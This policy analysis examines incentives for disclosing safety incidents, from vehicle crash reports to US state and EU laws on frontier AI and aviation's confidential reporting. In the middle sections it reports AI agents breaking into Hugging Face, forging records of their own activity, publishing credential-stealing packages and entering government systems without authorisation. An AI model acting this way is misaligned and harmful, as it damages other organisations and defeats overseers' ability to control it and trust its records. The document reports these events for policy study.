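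Even a company with good data may report late. By August 2025, NHTSA had opened an investigation into Tesla reports that arrived months after the crashes (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 120 such reports and asked about crashes that customers had described to Tesla but that Tesla may never have reported. NHTSA had early indications that faulty communication modules in the cars had caused some of the delays, so they were not necessarily deliberate. The investigation was still open in October 2026.

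### Tesla's redactions and Waymo's crash rates

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA tells them to keep these requests narrow. But it withholds whatever a company has properly marked as confidential until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request, so a company can hide a narrative for some time without proving it contains a secret.

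Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, updated in October 2026, found that Tesla had redacted 99.9 per cent of the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla files about 85 per cent of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so the public cannot read what happened in most of the crashes on record. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, though it accepts that Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than anyone else's.

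In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold further data on eight reported crashes. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) argues that publication would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing how the company's software works, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. This is a fair argument for withholding detailed technical data, but a less convincing one for withholding short accounts of collisions, which Tesla's competitors routinely publish about their own cars. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions in crash narratives seemed to go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS crash reports all contain same 47 words*.

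Reporters have recovered some of the missing information. Electrek compared the time, place and vehicle in the redacted reports with local news and identified nine fatal crashes in which a Tesla system had been engaged. In one, in Ohio, every news outlet had described the car that killed a motorcyclist only as "a sedan". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added further cases in November. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and a reader would need the narrative to judge whether it did.

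In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had refiled all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports with the previously redacted narratives visible. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in July 2025 in which a remote operator took control, drove the car up a kerb and hit a metal fence. By November, Motorhead had counted five crashes with a remote operator driving. Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two of them only the narrative mentioned the operator, so anyone using the redacted data would have blamed the software for a human's driving.

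At least one later robotaxi report, from September, also has a readable narrative, which The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces. By October, Tesla had not extended the change to its driver-assistance reports. It may have more to gain from openness with robotaxis, because that service depends on regulators' approval and passengers' trust.

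Waymo publishes more than the order requires, including its mileage, its crash rates and data that outsiders can match to the federal reports. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, published in 2025, estimated that Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The researchers work for Waymo, and the human crash rate is itself an estimate, but outsiders can check much of the calculation.

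Waymo loses little by publishing a good safety record and may win passengers, as the theory of unravelling predicts. Tesla also publishes a favourable figure, claiming that cars using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead disputes the method and says that Full Self-Driving's record is getting worse. But the share of the system's miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year, and city driving is harder, so the crash rate could rise even if the software did not get worse. Tesla has for years redacted the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports while its rivals published theirs, so any suspicion among buyers has evidently not been enough to make it stop.

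### Cruise after the crash of 2 October 2023

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. Local News Matters (2024) reports that the car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

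Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said that it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging to the officials.

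The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because, it said, the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

The fines came later and were small. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for leaving details out of its reports (KSFO). In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), which lets a company avoid trial if it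 meets certain terms. A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The fines, about $2.1 million in total, were all for concealment. The other losses are harder to divide between the concealment and the crash. The DMV suspended the permits after learning about the dragging, which showed both that the cars had a dangerous fault and that Cruise had not been candid. Either might have been enough to justify the suspension. Cruise would have needed to fix the fault in any case, and probably to take its cars off the road while it did so. Cruise's position was also already weak, because the DMV had made it halve its San Francisco fleet in August after earlier incidents.

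Uber's experience suggests that a crash can do most of this damage even if the company conceals nothing. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests there eight days later without accusing it of hiding anything, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. Waymo kept operating after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. This is only weak evidence that candour protected the company, because the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour and the child's injuries were minor, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

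The concealment probably lengthened the suspension and led to the departure of managers Cruise might otherwise have kept. It is less likely to explain GM's exit 14 months later, since Cruise was losing large sums and needed much more money. But Cruise lost a valuable year in its race with Waymo, its main competitor, which kept carrying paying passengers in San Francisco while Cruise carried none.

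A few more months of operating alongside Waymo were worth far more to Cruise than the $2.1 million in fines, so even a company that knew the fines in advance would have been tempted to withhold information about a crash. The serious penalty was the loss of Cruise's permits, which a regulator can impose only on a firm that needs its permission to operate.

### California's disengagement reports

California has also required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving because of a failure, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Companies report their mileage too, so journalists could easily rank them by miles between disengagements.

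The ranking depended heavily on how each company decided when safety required the driver to take over. Apple's report for 2018 showed one disengagement every 1.1 miles, among the worst results in the state. Partway through that year, Apple began counting only the disengagements it considered important, and it then had 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Most of that difference came from the change in counting. A company that reported every takeover therefore looked much worse than one that chose which to report.

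Companies could also improve their disengagement scores by testing on empty roads, or by encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over, and the longer waits would make the tests more dangerous. The reports covered test driving but not commercial service, so a leading company's best-developed cars dropped out of the figures once the company began to carry paying passengers. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of more specific events, such as hard braking and cars getting stuck in traffic.

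OpenAI used similar discretion when it decided that its agents' visits to government websites were not breaches. If a reporting law leaves "incident" as loosely defined as "disengagement" was, the developer that defines it most broadly will appear to have the most dangerous models.

### What a mandate needs before it levels competition

Requiring every firm to report removes the penalty for disclosing alone only if firms that behave alike file similar reports. The federal order comes closer to this than California's disengagement rule, because an outsider can often verify that an airbag deployed or a tow truck came. But precise definitions miss some incidents. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it has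 not crashed, so the order doesn't require a report. A mandate for AI would similarly need to centre on incidents that outsiders can verify, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's system, and would need some other way to collect near misses.

Reports also need exposure data, which measure how much activity produced the incidents. For cars, this is the number of miles driven on each type of road. For AI agents, it might be the hours they ran with internet access, along with a description of how closely the developer monitored them. Without that description, a developer that searches its records poorly would appear to have safe models.

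US policy on crash reporting for automated vehicles is unsettled. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency programme (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A month later Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

NHTSA lets companies withhold only three fields, which is a stricter limit than the drilling states set with their trade-secret exemptions. However, one of those fields is the narrative, the only full account of the crash. NHTSA could publish every narrative by default after a short period, unless the company had shown that a particular phrase would help a competitor. Firms that already publish their narratives would then no longer look worse than firms that hide them.

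Penalties also have to outweigh what a firm gains by staying silent, given the chance that it won't be caught. The maximum under the order is $27,874 a day for each violation, so a single report 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million. For a related series of violations, the limit is about $139 million. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty is at most about $14 million, much less than a few months' lead can be worth.

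## The first reporting laws for frontier AI in US states and the European Union

In 2025 and 2026, three US states and the European Union turned several of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act that December and amended it the following March. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but one part applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how those developers can comply.

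The state laws mostly require developers to describe their precautions and follow them, without specifying what those precautions should be. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

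### What the laws require

The table compares the main duties. Its Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the signed law's audit duty, fines and start dates.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
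|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
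| Confidential reports | Incidents; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Incidents; under the code, the full safety framework and a report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | No annual audit; the code generally expects outside testing |
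| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. In practice, this includes every major developer.

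The state laws resemble one another because New York and Illinois largely copied California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the California and New York laws require identical frameworks and model reports. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But it reduced its maximum fines, which the original RAISE Act had set at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

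The states' requirements focus on catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer can meet the reporting duty for a new model by publishing a system card with the required information, so a company that already writes long safety reports has little to add.

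### How the laws treated the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

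The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts and is almost the same in all three state laws.

| Event | Further condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury results | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | The harm is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion | The known harm was far smaller |
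| A developer loses control of a frontier model | This causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The attack came closest to meeting the fourth part. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a collection of commentary from a legal research group, says that some of OpenAI's agents forged the records of their own activity. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. But someone would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and LawAI thinks developers cannot make that judgement with confidence. It is also unclear whether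 the internal model mainly responsible used enough computing power in training to count as a frontier model.

The attack was most naturally described as a loss of control, but the words "death or bodily injury" ruled out that description. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the same condition from New York's law, which probably would not have required a report of the attack either.

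California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

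The EU's AI Act might not have covered the attack either if OpenAI had followed only its literal wording. LawAI explains that the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and the Act seems to mean physical property. Lawmakers wrote the definition for complete AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared.

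Two later documents filled the gap. The European Commission's guidelines interpret serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks or a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to such a breach. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

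Another complication was that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. That release came before the break-in but after the wider incident had begun. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that OpenAI then had to report the internal model's actions too. The duty would have been much less certain if only unreleased models had taken part.

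OpenAI's notification is only modest evidence that the European rules work. The company told the public about the attack a day after discovering its own role in it, so it had little to lose by also telling officials. It did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain.

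A broader definition would not have made OpenAI's public announcement earlier. Counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, the EU code by 25 July and California's rule by 4 August. The laws could matter more for incidents that victims have not noticed, or that a developer would prefer to classify as minor.

### Proposals to cover near misses and internal use

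In August, California's governor issued an executive order asking officials to recommend a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. GovAI wants reporting laws to include near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

LawAI proposes that California base the duty to report incidents on events that outsiders can verify. A developer would have to report whenever a model evaded its controls or carried out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

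Near misses are harder to define. LawAI would require developers to report any other event they consider important to public safety or national security. This avoids punishing a company for honestly misjudging an event, but it also lets a company avoid reporting by deciding that nothing was important.

GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. If Hugging Face had been able to identify its attackers immediately, OpenAI would have had little chance of staying silent. GovAI also proposes independent investigations of serious enough incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and safe harbours, on a trial basis, for firms that report early and candidly. Developers would have to make plans to fix the failures, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

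California currently requires very little detail in incident reports. A developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use, and describe it in a "short and plain" statement. SB 53 does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. LawAI's proposal would let the office compel records and testimony. GovAI emphasizes independent investigation, which would make the state less dependent on the company's own account.

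The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to check their claims. Its report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) identifies important choices that California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The people with the expertise to answer such questions move between government and industry. Since finishing the report, one contributor has joined California's emergency office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

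Australia is considering rules of its own. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider making developers notify the authorities of AI incidents within a set time. It has not yet decided to impose that duty. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to government systems in June, but told the government only in mid-September. A deadline of 72 hours, or even 15 days, would have shortened that delay by weeks.

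### What silence costs now

The state laws deter developers from withholding information mainly where the omission is easy to see. A large developer must publish its safety report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model. If Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro under these rules, anyone could have noticed that the model card was three weeks late. The disadvantage of being the only firm to disclose should therefore shrink for routine safety reports, since every large competitor has to publish one.

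Developers may still be able to release a model before reporting on it. Under the Illinois bill, making a model available to others mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A company might argue that an "experimental" public release qualifies, though the argument would be weaker if ordinary customers were using the model for their work.

Requiring developers to publish a report also does little to ensure that it includes unfavourable findings. Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but they choose which tests to run and, unlike drug developers, don't have to register them in advance. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use have the same weakness. LawAI points out that a company can limit what California learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

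Developers also write their own safety frameworks. Breaking a published framework can lead to a fine, so promises that were once voluntary become enforceable. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although its new condition concerned its lead over competitors rather than legal risk. A framework that allows a developer to relax its safeguards when a rival does so seems to remain lawful if the developer publishes and explains the change. Publishing it at least helps rivals see what they are responding to.

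The laws have made disclosing an incident less risky for firms without making it much riskier to stay silent. Because reports to the state are confidential, a firm can file one without immediately alarming customers or drawing critical press coverage. Some political risk remains, since officials may pass the reports to legislators and other agencies. In California, a firm caught hiding a reportable incident faces a fine of at most $1 million.

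The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is very little compared with what an early release can earn. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. Suppose that concealing a fault lets a company of this size release its next model three weeks sooner, and that this raises its revenue over those three weeks by 1 per cent. The extra revenue is about $39 million. Even if only a quarter of that is profit, the gain is almost ten times the maximum fine. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000.

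The EU's maximum fine is much closer to the size of the incentive. At 3 per cent of annual revenue, it would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that fine is an expected loss of $150 million, more than the $39 million in extra revenue. The Commission would probably not impose the maximum for a single late report, and a company could dispute whether the duty applied. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a more serious threat and closer to the loss of permits that stopped Cruise's driverless cars.

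Under the state rules, a smaller frontier developer may face no fine for failing to report an incident. The Illinois bill requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but its main penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. In the two-firm game, the leader would face a small penalty for concealment and the follower would face none. This difference matters little while the fines are so low, but it would matter if states raised them without extending them to smaller firms.

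Employees and outsiders may make concealment riskier than the fines do. The states protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. New York and Illinois will also accept incident reports from the public, so a group such as Transluce could report an incident that a developer had left out.

Federal securities law may add to the unevenness. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to CNA. Google and Meta are already listed. If Anthropic completes its share sale while OpenAI stays private, Anthropic will have this duty and its closest rival will not. However, an attack on someone else's systems might not be material to Anthropic's investors.

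### What rivals can learn and whether releases must wait

Competitors will learn little from the incident reports. LawAI notes that California may share them with other government bodies but not with developers exposed to the same fault, and the public will get only an annual summary. Illinois exempts the reports from its freedom of information law and will publish anonymised totals from 2029. The totals may be hard to anonymise because the law covers so few companies, but engineers are unlikely to learn from them how to repair a model.

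The leader's technical lead is therefore fairly safe, but faults that several developers share can go undetected. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to search its own records and find three break-ins. If OpenAI had told only California, Anthropic would probably have carried on testing in the same way. LawAI suggests letting the state send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability. This would keep much of the safety benefit and spare the reporting firm public embarrassment, although competitors would still save some of the time and money needed to find the fault themselves.

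Published safety reports reveal more, but developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois is stricter about this exemption than the drilling states were, and calling something "proprietary" should not be enough to justify removing it. A developer must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

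It is less clear who would check the explanation. Illinois gives the outside auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the attorney general and the emergency agency are entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. So the only outsider sure to see the full text is an auditor the developer chooses and pays. The bill bars financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

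None of the laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. In the states, a developer can publish its report on the same day as the model, and the 24-hour notice that California and Illinois require for imminent danger to life does not itself stop a release. The EU code calls for a confidential report on each model around the time of release. This may delay a developer that has not prepared one, but the code sets no common waiting period. From 2027 Illinois will also require large developers to file an annual statement of who owns them and whom to contact, which shouldn't affect release dates.

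The leader's head start therefore stays much the same. Voluntary testing or a company's own framework may still delay a release, but the laws largely let the developer decide whether to delay.

### Who bears the fixed costs

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must do most of the compliance work. They have to maintain a framework, summarise their risk assessments and, in Illinois, pay for an annual audit. Mondaq advises companies covered by California's law to make one executive responsible for compliance, set internal procedures for identifying and reporting incidents, and have their chief lawyer review safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The law does not define when a company "discovers" an incident, so companies have to decide when the 15-day reporting period begins.

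Suppose that all of this costs $5 million a year, whatever the company's size. The table compares that cost with the maximum fines.

| Annual revenue | Hypothetical annual compliance cost of $5 million | Maximum first fine in the states | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1% of revenue | 0.2% | At least 3% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.02% | 3% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.002% | 3% |

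Flat fines have the same defect as fixed costs. They burden the smallest companies most and are barely noticeable to the largest. The actual cost of compliance may be well below $5 million, especially for a developer that already publishes safety reports. Iliev estimated that the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule cost companies near its threshold about $530,000 a year in extra audit fees. But an AI audit could cost more because few people are qualified to do one.

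California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was going through the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had added the lower threshold in an earlier analysis to avoid overburdening small start-ups. For a firm with $100 million in revenue, the hypothetical $5 million cost would be 5 per cent of revenue. The higher threshold spares the firms for which the cost would be worst, though they still have to publish a basic report on each frontier model and disclose critical incidents. The Illinois bill also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

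Illinois and California apply the revenue test to the previous calendar year, which gives a fast-growing company some time to prepare. A developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would not become a large developer until January 2029. By then it might be one of the market leaders. Anthropic's growth since early 2025 shows that a company can grow this quickly.

Illinois also charges large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law, but does not specify how it will calculate the shares. If six companies split a hypothetical $3 million equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.001 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would remove this advantage for the larger company.

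A fixed computing threshold may become both too broad and too narrow over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq. Many of the later ones will be well behind the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models. LawAI argues that better training methods will soon produce models that are more capable than today's best but fall below the threshold. The Illinois bill counts the computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training, which makes it somewhat harder to stay just below the threshold.

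A developer that operates in all these jurisdictions has to follow several versions of nearly the same rules. It will probably design its procedures around the shortest deadline and the broadest definition. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, lists the RAISE Act among the state AI laws it most dislikes and complains of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. Illinois has tried to reduce the overlap by allowing developers to comply through an equivalent federal law, if one is passed.

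### Why leading firms ask for mandates

OpenAI has become one of the more prominent supporters of these laws. It endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. On 22 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

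OpenAI's call for stronger AI safety laws in California was less of a reversal than some reports suggested. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the bill was proposed in January 2025. Engadget may have meant SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that California's governor vetoed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) describes an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI warned California about the cost of fragmented rules but did not name SB 53. Diario TI interprets the shift as a change of emphasis rather than the end of formal opposition.

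A firm may sincerely want a mandate so that rivals can't undercut it. In the two-firm game, both companies gain if both disclose, but neither can safely go first. Asking for a law that binds both is therefore in each firm's interest and the public's. OpenAI had a particularly strong reason to ask for one in August, since it had already disclosed a serious incident and was attracting more attention from state officials than its rivals.

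Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) offers a less generous explanation: a dominant firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. The competitors do not have to leave the market. If they produce less or charge more, the dominant firm can raise its own prices or win more sales. In the hypothetical example, a company has $50 billion in revenue and a rule costs it $5 million a year. If the burden on smaller rivals let that company keep its prices 0.1 per cent higher without losing customers, it would gain $50 million.

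This mechanism probably works less well in AI than the arithmetic suggests. Prices depend on competition among several large companies and on cheap open models, and a small developer with slightly higher costs has little influence on them. The $500 million threshold also exempts many of the rivals that a leader could most easily harm. The larger gain may be in reputation, because business customers and investors may trust a developer more if it already meets the legal standard. That would resemble the effect of the 1999 bulletin board rule, when companies that already filed accounts gained value as thousands of non-filers left.

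The history of SB 53 is some evidence against the idea that leading firms planned the law to burden their competitors. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The industry lobbying that Winshell describes weakened the bill and made compliance cheaper for everyone. Still, a company can lobby against a costly bill and later support the milder law that results, especially once it has paid to comply.

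In August, OpenAI proposed a duty to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and force rivals to look for similar incidents of their own. It would probably not cover the 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, as they exposed nothing confidential. OpenAI could also argue that its agents' visits to US government websites were not covered, because it did not regard them as breaches. LawAI's proposal would cover more of the incidents that have embarrassed OpenAI, since it would require reports of a model's escape from its developer's controls even if the model breached no outside system.

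In June OpenAI published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism", which would write the main state requirements into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single standard would save every developer the cost of following several sets of rules, but it would also prevent California from closing gaps like the one the Hugging Face attack exposed, leaving that to Congress.

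The same dispute has affected the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks its sweeping limits on state laws would make it harmful overall as written. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, neither this bill nor any other federal proposal for mandatory reporting had become law by late November.

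A developer's position on costs and fines may reveal more about its motives than its support for a mandate does. A company that mainly fears being undercut should welcome fines that rise with revenue, because low flat fines leave its largest rivals free to conceal information. It should also object little to audit fees that are lower for small firms. A company hoping to burden its rivals would prefer fixed fees and a lower revenue threshold. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 fits either motive, because the law combines annual audits and flat fines with an exemption for smaller firms.

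## Confidential reporting in aviation and the US federal plan for AI incidents

The state laws keep incident reports confidential, which spares the reporting company bad publicity but means its competitors learn almost nothing. For fifty years, US aviation has had a reporting system that shares the lessons from reports without revealing who made them. Federal officials began planning a reporting system for AI in October 2026, and parts of it resemble the aviation system.

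### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 by offering leniency to people who reported close calls. Pilots had good reason to distrust the offer, because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA has expertise in aircraft but no power to punish pilots, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

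Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 700 feet too high, but doesn't hit anything. She sends NASA an account, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst may phone her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her. It removes the names of people and airlines from the account before adding it to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without giving names.

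The stamped strip protects the pilot if the FAA discovers the climb on its own, for instance from radar. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or events that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

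A second scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, protects airlines. Since 2007 airlines have pooled data from their flight recorders and reports from their staff. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data under agreements that keep the FAA from using it to punish anyone. An airline can compare its own rate of badly judged landings with the industry average, but it can't look up a competitor's rate. No airline is visibly the first to admit a problem, so an airline loses almost nothing by disclosing first.

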